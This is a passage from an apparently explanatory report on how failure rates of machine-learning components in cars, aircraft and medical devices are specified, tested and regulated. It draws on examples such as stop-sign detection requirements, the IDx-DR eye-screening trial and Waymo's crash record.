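A system with a usable estimate can decline to answer when the chance of error is too high. It then has two figures to report, the share of inputs it refuses and the failure rate on those it accepts. For the 10,000 images in the calibration table, they are:

| Minimum confidence | Share refused | Failure rate on accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 11.7% |
| 70% | 10% | 6.9% |
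| 90% | 20% | 4.0% |
| 99% | 40% | 2.0% |

Refusing 40% of the images cuts the failure rate to about a sixth, but the network would have labelled 74% of the refused images correctly.

The traffic-sign wrapper gives a similar result. If a car used only the answers with the 0.72% bound, it would reject 34.1% of all answers. The overall error rate was 5.57%, so if the bound is correct, between 15% and 16% of the rejected answers were wrong and about 85% were right.

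Refusing to answer when uncertain works only if the estimates rank wrong answers as more doubtful than right ones. A common measure of this, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) compares methods for models that generate text and reports average AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.76. At that level, a system would still give many wrong answers and withhold many right ones.

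When a system refuses to answer, a hospital can pass the doubtful scan to a radiologist, but a car at motorway speed needs a safe action at once. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) filter actions instead of answers. They estimate a confidence interval for the rate of each kind of perception error, and use these intervals to track which situations the machine could be in, given everything it has observed. A program called a shield blocks any action that might be too dangerous in one of those situations. The shield guarantees a minimum level of safety over a limited number of steps if the true error rates lie within the intervals and engineers know how the machine responds to each action.

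### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

All these estimates come from past examples, so they may be meaningless for kinds of input that those examples don't include. Many systems therefore add a detector for unfamiliar inputs. Uncertainty wrappers include one, which might use satellite positioning to check that a car is still in the country its network was trained for. The study by Groß and colleagues and the blood-cell study both left this component out because all their test data came from the intended setting. Fraunhofer IESE has also tried statistical measures of the distance between current inputs and earlier data.

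A detector can raise a false alarm or miss an unfamiliar input. Engineers can limit false alarms with a variant of conformal prediction. They calculate unfamiliarity scores for a set of normal inputs and set the alarm threshold so that a new normal input's score has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. This gives no guarantee about misses, because the calculation uses no unfamiliar inputs.

Even a good detector of unfamiliar inputs can produce mostly false alarms. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 90% of these with a 5% false-alarm rate, then 100,000 inputs will produce 90 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones, and operators may well start to ignore the alarms.

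The danger comes from inputs on which the model fails and the detector raises no alarm. If the model fails on 10 out of 100 unfamiliar inputs and the detector misses 10, both will fail on about one input if their failures are independent, but on all 10 if their failures occur on the same inputs.

Direct measurements of how often a model and its detector fail on the same input seem to be lacking. The nearest evidence comes from other dependent errors, such as those on successive frames and in Knight and Leveson's separately written programs. A detector that relies on the network's internal features could also plausibly fail when the network does. If those features omit whatever makes an input unusual, the detector will classify the input as normal while the network mislabels it.

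Engineers who cannot show that the model and detector fail independently can test them as one component, counting a failure whenever the model is wrong and the detector raises no alarm. The usual 299 tests without a failure would then support a 1% bound on the failure rate, but only for the kinds of unfamiliar input that the testers had collected.

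## How is a safety requirement written when some failures are expected?

Safety requirements for conventional software are often absolute. For example, a signalling program must never show green while a train occupies the track ahead. A learned detector will eventually break any such rule, so its requirement has to state how often it may fail. It also has to define what is counted and under what conditions. "The network shall detect stop signs with 95% accuracy" defines neither, so two honest testers could reach opposite verdicts on the same network if one counts video frames from clear days and the other counts approaches to signs in fog.

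### What the requirement has to name

Here is a version that a test could settle, with invented figures:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Input class | Stop signs on the car's planned path, by day, in fog with visibility of 50 to 200 metres |
| Trial | One approach to one sign, starting 80 metres away |
| Failure | The system has not recognised the sign by the time the car is 40 metres from it |
| Maximum rate | 1 in 1,000 approaches |
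| Confidence | 95%, with the number of approaches fixed in advance |
| Distribution of inputs | Approaches drawn at random from foggy drives in the regions where the car will be sold |
| Overall limit | 1 in 5,000 approaches in all weather |

Leaving out any of these parts makes the test easier to pass without making the car safer. If the definition of failure didn't mention 40 metres, a network could pass by recognising each sign only as the car drove past it. If the requirement didn't name a distribution, testers could choose the foggy roads that the network handles best.

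False detections need their own limit, because a network that reported a stop sign in every image would never miss one. They also need a different trial, such as an hour of driving, because a false detection happens where there is no sign to approach.

The limits for fog and for all weather have to be consistent. If 3% of approaches are in fog, a failure rate of 0.1% there uses 0.003 percentage points of the overall limit of 0.02%, which leaves a limit of about 0.0175% for clear weather. In a region where 30% of approaches are foggy, a network that fails at exactly these rates in fog and clear weather would fail on 0.042% of approaches, about twice the overall limit. Engineers can avoid this by giving every class the same limit, because a network that meets it in every class also meets it for any mix of classes. But showing a failure rate of 0.02% in fog would take about 15,000 failure-free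 foggy approaches, instead of the 3,000 needed to show 0.1%.

### Dividing up the risk of a whole system

Engineers start with the harm that the whole system could do and work back to its components, because people care about collisions rather than wrong labels. Dong and colleagues do this for a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipelines and wind-farm cables. The vehicle has to find every item on its list, avoid collisions, keep a safe distance from the equipment and return to its dock.

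The analysis begins with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. A team of experts goes through the connections between components and asks what would happen if the data were missing, late or wrong. One entry covers a wrong value sent from the object detector to the route planner. The cause is a mislabelled object, and the consequences include erratic navigation, a collision and a failed inspection. The suggested remedies are acoustic guidance, a minimum reliability for the network on critical objects, and a larger distance from the equipment whenever the network is uncertain.

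The team then traces the chain of events from each cause to each consequence. These chains form the branches of a fault tree, with a violation such as "loss of safe distance" at the top. The probabilities of several events roughly add if any one of them is enough to cause the next event, and multiply if all of them must happen together and they are independent. Engineers can calculate upwards from component failure rates, or start with a tolerable rate at the top and look for component rates that would achieve it. If the network can't achieve its required rate, they retrain it or improve something else.

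Dong and colleagues do not set a number for the top of their tree. They would base it on the record of human divers and remote operators, but too few data exist, and they urge the industry to collect more. As an example of how such a number is divided, suppose the vehicle is allowed to come too close to equipment on 1 mission in 10,000, and engineers allot half of that to mechanical faults. The other half, 1 in 20,000, is for cases in which the network mislabels an object and a sonar backup also fails. If the backup fails in 1% of the cases where the network mislabels an object, the network is allowed to make a dangerous error on 1 mission in 200. With 50 objects per mission, that is about 1 object in 10,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

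The result depends heavily on how often the backup fails *when the network has failed*, which may be much higher than how often it fails in general. If the backup failed in half of the cases where the network failed, the network's limit would fall to 1 object in 500,000 and the number of trials would rise to 1.5 million.

Average failure rates can hide this kind of dependence. Take the stop-sign network from earlier, which misses 0.1% of signs in clear weather and 10% in fog, and add a second network with the same rates. If 3% of inputs are foggy, each network misses about 0.4% overall. Multiplying the averages suggests that both will miss the same sign about once in 63,000 times. But even if their errors are independent within each kind of weather, the true rate is

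0.97 × 0.001² + 0.03 × 0.1² ≈ 0.0003,

or about once in 3,300 times. Engineers should therefore work through the tree separately for each input class and combine the results at the end.

Dong and colleagues developed requirements only for the labels. They left object position, detection timing and object tracking to future work, so a vehicle could meet the label requirements and still detect a pipeline too late.

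### From missed signs to video frames

Hawkins's traffic-sign example, written to show how carmakers might apply the specification ISO/PAS 8800, takes the division further, down to single video frames. A hazard analysis first sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers divide this by the number of signs the car will meet to get the permitted probability of missing any one sign. They then consider the camera's frame rate, the car's stopping distance and how its decision program combines frames to set the example's first safety requirement, which is that the network must correctly detect stop signs in 95% of frames in which one exists within 80 metres.

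Hawkins doesn't state how many misses are permitted, so nobody can check whether 95% of frames is enough. For example, if the car may miss one sign in 100,000 miles and meets 50 signs per 1,000 miles, it may miss 1 sign in 5,000. This rate depends on the route. In a city with 200 signs per 1,000 miles, a car with that miss rate would miss four signs in 100,000 miles.

The step from signs to frames is much less well justified. Suppose each approach produces ten frames, and the network misses exactly 5% of all frames.

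| Pattern of missed frames | Signs missed in all ten frames |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| The network misses all ten frames or none | 1 in 20 |
| The network misses only the most distant frame, for half the signs | None |

All three networks meet the 95% requirement. If the limit is 1 missed sign in 5,000, one network is far safer than required, one misses signs 250 times as often as allowed, and one never misses a sign.

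The figure for independent errors is 0.05 to the tenth power. But real errors tend to come in runs, as earlier sections showed, and independence looks even less believable with more frames. A car at 30 miles per hour covers 80 metres in about six seconds, and a camera taking ten frames a second would record 60 frames in that time. If errors were independent, the chance of missing the sign in every frame would be about 1 in 10^78.

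The rate of missed signs also depends on the decision program. If the program brakes only when the sign is detected in at least six of ten frames, the car would miss about 1 sign in 16,000, not 1 in 10 trillion, even with independent errors. Requiring more detections protects against false detections but causes more misses.

Counting frames also gives more weight to slow approaches. In a test with 100 signs, the car might pass 90 at speed, recording 60 frames of each, and queue near the other 10, recording 300 frames of each. If the network detects those 10 signs in every frame, it can miss seven of the other 90 completely and still detect the sign in 95% of all frames.

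Engineers can avoid this conversion by scoring approaches instead of frames. The requirement for frames looks easy to test, because 59 independent frames without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 95% confidence. Showing a failure rate below 1 sign in 5,000 with the same confidence takes about 15,000 failure-free approaches, or 300,000 miles of driving at 50 signs per 1,000 miles. Recorded video can supply some of these approaches, but someone still has to find and label the signs.

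The example's second requirement limits false detections, such as mistaking an advertising board for a stop sign, which could cause a rear-end collision. Where no sign exists, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Literally, this would allow a network to detect a nonexistent sign in 98% of frames. Hawkins probably means that the network must avoid false detections in more than 99% of frames, although "probability" could also refer to the network's own confidence score. Even a requirement to avoid them in more than 99% of frames would allow up to 360 false detections an hour at ten frames a second. The decision program could filter out isolated ones, but the network might mistake the same advertising board for a sign in every frame.

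A third requirement is that the network must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

### From three requirements to one score

Hawkins next replaces the three requirements with a single one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines *recall*, the share of real signs that the network finds, and *precision*, the share of its detections that are correct. Lowering the confidence required to report a sign usually raises recall and reduces precision. *Average precision* is the average of the precision as recall goes from 0 to 1, counting precision as zero at any recall the network never reaches. Mean average precision is the mean of this value over all the labels.

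Very different detectors can have the same average precision. One that finds 90% of signs and never raises a false alarm scores 0.90. So does one that finds every sign but is wrong in a tenth of its detections at every confidence setting. The first misses 10% of frames, twice what the original requirement allows, and still passes. Hawkins says developers must justify the 0.90 by showing that it satisfies all three safety requirements. This example suggests that they cannot do this for the score alone, and that they should keep separate limits for misses and false alarms.

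Precision also depends on how many frames without signs the testers include. For example, a network might detect 95% of signs and raise a false alarm in 1% of the frames without one. Its precision is 99% on a test set where half the frames contain a sign, but 49% on a road where one frame in 100 does, because there are many more frames without signs that can trigger false alarms.

Position is even harder to capture. The score counts a detection as correct if the network's box overlaps sufficiently with the true box, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the network's box is 10% too wide and 10% too tall, the overlap is 0.83, well above the common threshold of 0.5. But if the car judged distance from the size of the box, it would place a sign 80 metres away at about 73 metres, an error of 7 metres where the requirement allows 1.2. Hawkins asks developers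 to calculate distances from the video and show that a box with too little overlap to satisfy the score also breaks the position requirement. Safety depends on the converse, that every box which breaks the position requirement fails the overlap test, but the box in this example would pass it.

The score must hold over stated ranges of the six conditions listed earlier, such as rain, fog and glare. Hawkins does not specify whether this applies to the average over the ranges or to every combination in them. If the average is enough, a network could score 0.98 with no fog, light fog and medium fog but only 0.66 in heavy fog, and still reach 0.90. The example avoids a similar problem with averaging over sign types by applying the limit to stop signs alone. If it averaged over all 43 types and the others each scored 0.92, stop signs could score as little as 0.06 and the average would still reach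 0.90.

### The missing confidence level

None of these requirements specifies a statistical confidence level. Without one, a developer might reasonably pass any network that detects at least 95 of 100 test frames. A network that really misses 8% of frames would have an 18% chance of passing. If a network misses exactly five of 100 independent frames, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 10%. For 500 misses in 10,000 frames, the bound is 5.4%, so even the larger test would not show with 95% confidence that the network meets the 5% limit.

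Hawkins doesn't explain the omission. The document illustrates a whole development process, and a fixed threshold keeps the example simple. Mean average precision also has no simple binomial bound, because it does not count successes and failures in independent trials. Testers can estimate a bound by *bootstrapping*. They draw a random sample from the approaches they tested, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score. They do this thousands of times. If 95% of the recalculated scores are above 0.90, that is reasonable evidence that the network meets the limit on similar roads. They have to resample whole approaches, because resampling single frames would treat frames from the same approach as independent.

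The example also includes a requirement with no number. Developers must show that the network is no worse than a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog. The evidence offered is the artificial-haze test described earlier, but it doesn't include a measurement of how human drivers do in the same conditions.

### Numbers in standards and law

Existing rules set very different figures, and apply them to different things.

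| Rule | Figure | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Fewer than 10^-5 (level 1) to 10^-8 (level 4) dangerous failures per hour | A safety function in continuous use |
| Civil aviation | Fewer than 10^-9 per flight hour | Each failure condition that could destroy an airliner |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation, as an indication | A whole automated driving system |
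| EU AI Act | None | High-risk AI systems |

The electronics standard IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels. For a function that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, level 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 demands and level 4 fewer than one in 10,000. Engineers can calculate such rates for hardware from records of worn-out parts. For software, the standard mainly prescribes more rigorous development methods at higher levels, though it also recommends probabilistic testing. These methods fit learned models badly. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), published by the IET, a British engineering institution, describes a gap between the methods used to build AI and those recommended in conventional standards, which developers are expected to fill with other safety arguments.

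Aviation's figure of one in a billion per flight hour comes from dividing up a larger risk. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of those. Regulators therefore aimed for fewer than one such accident in ten million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 failure conditions that could destroy it, and gave each an equal share. The figure applies to each failure condition. The software involved instead receives a design assurance level from A (the most critical) to E.

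Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union, lets manufacturers choose their acceptance criteria. They must take account of accident data, careful human driving and the state of the art, where such information is available. The figure of 10^-7 fatalities per hour of operation appears only in a footnote, where it is described as "indicative". Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, lists injuries, collisions and impact energy as alternatives. It also explains that the figure comes from overall EU accident data, which don't show how careful drivers perform, and suggests making the criteria stricter over time.

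Showing with 95% confidence that cars cause no more than 10^-7 deaths per hour would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death, or 34 years for 100 cars running day and night. Because the limit is set per hour, a shuttle at 10 miles per hour could cause six times as many deaths per mile as a car at 60 miles per hour and still meet it.

The same regulation also contains absolute requirements, which specify no failure rate. For example, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 kilometres per hour must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses its path at 5 kilometres per hour or less. An authority that ran this test ten times without a collision could conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the vehicle would hit fewer than 26% of such pedestrians. The JRC treats the 10^-7 figure as a separate check on the remaining risk in unusual situations that the specific requirements don't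 cover.

Its guidance also allows manufacturers to split a criterion among components and test each one on the road, provided that harm occurs only if all of them fail at once and their failures are sufficiently independent. This can greatly reduce the driving needed. Suppose a death can occur only if a camera system and a radar system both fail in the same hour. Each system could then be allowed to fail once in about 3,200 hours, and showing that it meets this limit would take about 9,500 failure-free hours, instead of the 30 million needed to test the combined system directly. But if just 1% of the camera's failures coincided with a radar failure, the combined failure rate would be about 30 times the overall limit, and tests of 9,500 hours would be very unlikely to reveal it.

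Since 2022 the EU has limited registrations of each type of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* adds technical requirements for automated valet parking so that manufacturers can produce vehicles with these systems in unlimited numbers. It does not change the footnote.

The EU AI Act contains no figure of this kind. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the instructions for use must declare that level and the metric behind it. Two developers could both declare 95% for detecting stop signs, one counting frames and the other counting approaches to a sign, and a buyer could not compare them without the details in the first table above.

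### Rules still in draft

ISO published the first edition of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. The document is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. One clause covers the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and another covers choosing measures and thresholds.

Aviation is at an earlier stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the AI Act. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described the first as a proposal. In June 2026 the agency also released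 a draft of its third concept paper on AI. The draft extends its technical guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and to systems that act with little or no human intervention.

European and American industry committees are jointly writing a more detailed standard for learned components, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to American regulators, gave a publication target of June 2026. At the time of the presentation, the committees were working through about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European committee's web page, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting documents to follow in mid-2027.

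The first edition will cover only models that finish learning before they enter service, and only up to design assurance level C. Level C is for functions whose failure would have "major" effects, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload, but would not be expected to cause deaths. The committees have not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, so the standard will not apply to functions with the one-in-a-billion target.

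### Should the error rate enter the safety assessment?

Engineers who write these rules disagree about how to treat a learned component's error rate. One view follows the tradition of airliner software, in which developers meet a list of objectives without assigning the software a failure rate. SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation applies this view to machine learning. It treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, and leaves existing methods for assessing the whole aircraft largely unchanged.

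This caution is reasonable because a measured rate holds only for one operational profile, yet in a fault tree it looks as well established as the failure rate of a pump. Good development practice can also catch faults that tests on a standard data set would miss. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer give the example of a model trained on powerful computers and then converted to run on an aircraft's limited hardware. The conversion can subtly change the model's behaviour, so under the draft standard, developers check that the installed model still performs like the trained one.

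Some of the usual evidence of careful development means little for a neural network. For example, software testers measure coverage, which is how much of a program their tests have run. Every neuron helps process every input, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned that the draft standard concentrates on the development process rather than on the finished model. The agency expects developers to set requirements for the model's properties, including its expected error and the statistical confidence in its output, and to show that the installed system meets them.

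The two sides are closer than they sound. EASA's guidance concentrates on the learning process, but it also calls for developers to provide measurable bounds on how well a model will perform on new inputs. The presentation that calls a model either correct or incorrect also treats safety in machine learning as meeting set performance thresholds and accepting some error. A model that is allowed to fail on 1% of inputs can therefore be "correct" and still fail that often, and whoever assesses the aircraft needs to know that failure rate.

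Experience so far does not cover the harder cases. The FAA and Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, have agreed on how to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. Collins deliberately chose a function at level D, the lowest level with any effect on safety, and a pilot considers every recommendation, so nobody had to decide whether the network's error rate could support a claim about accidents.

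A third option is to design the system so that the learned component's errors cannot cause harm by themselves. For instance, a simple conventional program could reject any altitude that the aircraft can't safely reach. Engineers could then assume that the network is always wrong and place the whole safety requirement on the simple program. This works where a simple rule can recognise a dangerous output. Catching a missed stop sign is much harder, because the program would need another source of information about where the signs are, such as an up-to-date map.

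Even with a good monitor, the network's error rate affects how often dangerous outputs get through. Suppose a monitor misses one dangerous output in 10,000. If the network produces one dangerous output an hour, one will get past the monitor every 10,000 hours on average. To reduce this to one in 10 million hours with the same monitor, the network must produce only one dangerous output every 1,000 hours, so its failure rate still has to be measured.

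## When is the evidence enough to accept a system?

A regulator with a written limit and a set of test results still has to decide whether to approve the system. It could accept a system that is too dangerous or reject one that is safe enough, and the 95% confidence level limits only the probability of the first mistake.

The usual test for a 1% limit on the failure rate is 299 trials without a failure, which a system exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time. But the test also often rejects systems that meet the limit. A system with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, passes only 22% of the time (0.995^299 ≈ 0.22), and one with a failure rate of 0.1% passes 74% of the time.

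Testers can reject fewer good systems by running more trials and allowing some failures. Every row of this table keeps the chance of accepting a system at the 1% limit to 5%:

| Failures allowed | Trials | Chance that a 0.5% system passes | Chance that a 0.1% system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 77% | over 99.9% |
| 17 | 2,546 | 90% | over 99.9% |

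The system that fails on 0.5% of inputs needs more than eight times as many trials as the failure-free test to have a 90% chance of passing. A system that fails on only 0.1% of inputs needs fewer, since 628 trials give it a 97% chance.

The result also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the regulator accepted every system unless the tests showed, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate was above 1%. In 299 trials, it would take at least seven failures to reject a system. A system that failed on 2% of inputs would be accepted about 61% of the time.

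### A detector of diabetic eye disease

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician checking the images. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the developer-funded trial behind the decision.

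The researchers set the pass mark in advance, with advice from the FDA. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags, and *specificity* is the share without the disease whom it clears. To pass, the system had to show that its sensitivity was above 75% and its specificity above 77.5%, with at most a 2.5% chance of a false pass on each. The researchers also chose sample sizes that would give a system with 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity at least an 85% chance of passing each test. An outside company locked the software and held the results, so the developer could not change either during the trial.

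The trial enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care clinics. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Three expert readers served as the oracle by grading wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same eyes, taken by certified photographers.

| | Correct results | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | Had to exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 75% |
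| Specificity | 556 of 621 | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 77.5% |

The paper's summary compares the 87.2% with 85% and reports that the system exceeded its target. The confidence interval starts at 81.8%, though, so the trial supports a claim of more than 75% but not of more than 85%. By a simple binomial calculation, the system could have missed 37 of the 198 patients and still passed.

Partway through, the researchers began recruiting patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases of the disease. They adjusted the specificity for this, which is why it differs from the raw 89.5%. Among the 500 analysed patients recruited in the ordinary way, 97 (19%) had the disease. At that rate, a clinic that screened 1,000 patients would miss about 25 cases and refer about 75 people without the disease. About 3% of the patients the system cleared would have the disease.

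The table leaves out 73 patients who completed the trial. The system rejected the images of 33 patients as too poor to read, and ten of those patients had the disease. If these ten counted as misses, sensitivity would fall to 83%, though a clinic would presumably send such patients to a specialist.

The other 40 lacked a complete expert grading. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated the result if the system had been wrong about all of them. Sensitivity would be 80.7%, with an interval starting at 76.7%, so the system would still pass. The percentages imply 173 correct results out of 214, for which an ordinary binomial interval starts at almost exactly 75%. The worst case is therefore closer to failing than the published interval suggests, although the system is very unlikely to have been wrong about all 40.

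Results for smaller groups are much less certain. The system flagged all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease, but with so few patients, the upper bound on the miss rate is still 17%. The researchers found no significant differences in sensitivity by race, but only 12 of the analysed patients were Asian, and most of those probably did not have the disease.

More recent trials of such systems follow a similar plan. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a 2023 trial of a successor to IDx-DR, which uses a cheaper handheld camera and takes one picture of each eye instead of two. The FDA again advised on the endpoints, statistics and design. The researchers registered their plan publicly, but nearly four weeks after enrolment began. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues,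 2026) reports three such trials of a competing system, with more than 1,200 patients. Trials on new patients, in the setting where the device will be used, still seem to be the normal evidence for this kind of device.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's best-known evidence comes from cars already in service. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with the number expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same places. The counts below follow from its published figures:

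| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. Three observed crashes are consistent, at 95% confidence, with an expected number of up to about nine, still far below 58. Any serious doubt concerns the benchmark, which Waymo built in four steps:

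1. Take police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways.
2. Divide by the miles that people drove on the same kinds of road.
3. For injury crashes, add an allowance for the 32% that drivers are thought not to report.
4. Reweight the result to match the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most, because crash rates are generally higher in dense areas.

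Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues had earlier compared Waymo's crash rates over its first 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*.

The allowance for unreported crashes is uncertain, but without it the human rate would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.6, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. The two rates should also count the same thing, because a collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022 American drivers had 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes, so comparing its rate with 1.9 rather than 3.3 would make its cars look worse than they are.

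In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. They note that adjusting for unreported crashes assumes these resemble the minor incidents that Waymo has to report. Instead, they read the description of every incident up to the end of 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The judgements were subjective, but human drivers would have had about 200 crashes over that distance, so Waymo's rate would be higher only if the researchers had missed nearly 140 reportable crashes.

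The two comparisons differ more for individual cities. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, whereas IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a 35% reduction in all crashes worth reporting. Part of the gap comes from counting different crashes, and part probably comes from the fourth step, since IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area. IIHS also complains that companies do not have to publish their mileage. Waymo does so voluntarily, but its competitors do not, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates.

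Before releasing each version of the system, Waymo argues in a separate safety case that its cars are safe enough. It then uses the crash record to check whether the process is working, and doesn't present the comparison as proof that the cars are safe enough.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then also paused freeway rides in its other markets, but kept its cars running on ordinary streets. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents"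 and said nobody had been hurt in the closure.

EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) describes earlier incidents from a June federal recall filing that covered 3,871 driving systems. Six occurred in Phoenix in April, and on one day in May seven cars entered closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to the filing, the system could miss a work zone, or give priority to another hazard, and continue at freeway speed. Waymo stopped freeway rides, changed the software and later resumed them. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the DMV's spokesman as saying that the new incidents had followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions".

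This weakness could not have shown up in Waymo's crash record. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, and the record counts crashes, but these cars hit no one when they entered places where people were working. The problem might have gone unnoticed even if the record had included such closures. If the cars had met one closure every 100,000 miles and injured somebody at 1% of them, they would have had about 27 more injury crashes over 271 million miles, and the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%.

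In July 2026 Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that driverless vehicles should be judged on data from millions of miles, not on a viral video or an isolated incident. That standard is reasonable for claims about average safety. But the November closure was evidence about a narrower claim, that Waymo had fixed a known fault, and a single recurrence can seriously weaken such a claim.

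To estimate how often the cars enter closures, we need to know how many closures they have met. The three cars on Route 101 should probably count as one failure, because the same thing presumably misled all three. If the cars had met 2,000 closures since the repair and entered one, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.24%. Whether that is tolerable, with workers on foot and cars at full speed, is a policy question.

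The DMV responded by restricting the operational design domain, which removes the dangerous input class from the operational profile and leaves the rest of the service running. This works only if the car can detect when it is about to leave the permitted domain. A map shows where the freeways are, but the cars had failed to recognise closures, so a ban only on driving through closures would have relied on the ability that was in doubt.

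### How low should the limit be?

Safety engineers and regulators have several principles for choosing the limit, which no calculation can set. British law requires employers to make risks *as low as reasonably practicable*, which means they must adopt any further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A system can therefore pass a numerical test and still be unacceptable because a cheap improvement is available. If a second photograph of each eye would reveal many more cases at little cost, a clinic would have to take it.

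A second principle, long used on French railways, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. In the earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, so even the trial's 75% threshold would have been an improvement. Many patients would otherwise have no examination, because fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes checked as often as doctors recommend.

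People often ask that self-driving cars perform better than human drivers, but how strict that standard is depends on which humans they mean. Waymo uses the average of everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard. Waymo uses a model of such a driver to test how well its software avoids collisions, but it can't calculate a real crash rate for these drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

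A system can also pass a comparison of total deaths while moving risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in some region kill 100 people a year, two of them road workers, and driverless cars would kill 50, ten of them road workers. The cars would halve total deaths but kill five times as many road workers. A regulator who objects to this needs a limit for road workers as well as one for the total.

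Stricter limits also have a drawback. A regulator that demands a system ten times as safe as human drivers will reject systems that are only five times as safe, and the drivers those systems would have replaced will go on killing people.

### Should a regulator issue a statistical certificate?

Levy and Perl criticize the main AI laws for requiring "acceptable" risk without defining it. They propose that a public authority set the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input variations the system must handle, ε. The developer or an independent body would then run RoMA and gRoMA, the tools described earlier, to estimate how often small alterations to an input cause errors. The system would receive a certificate only if the resulting upper bound on the failure probability is no higher than δ.

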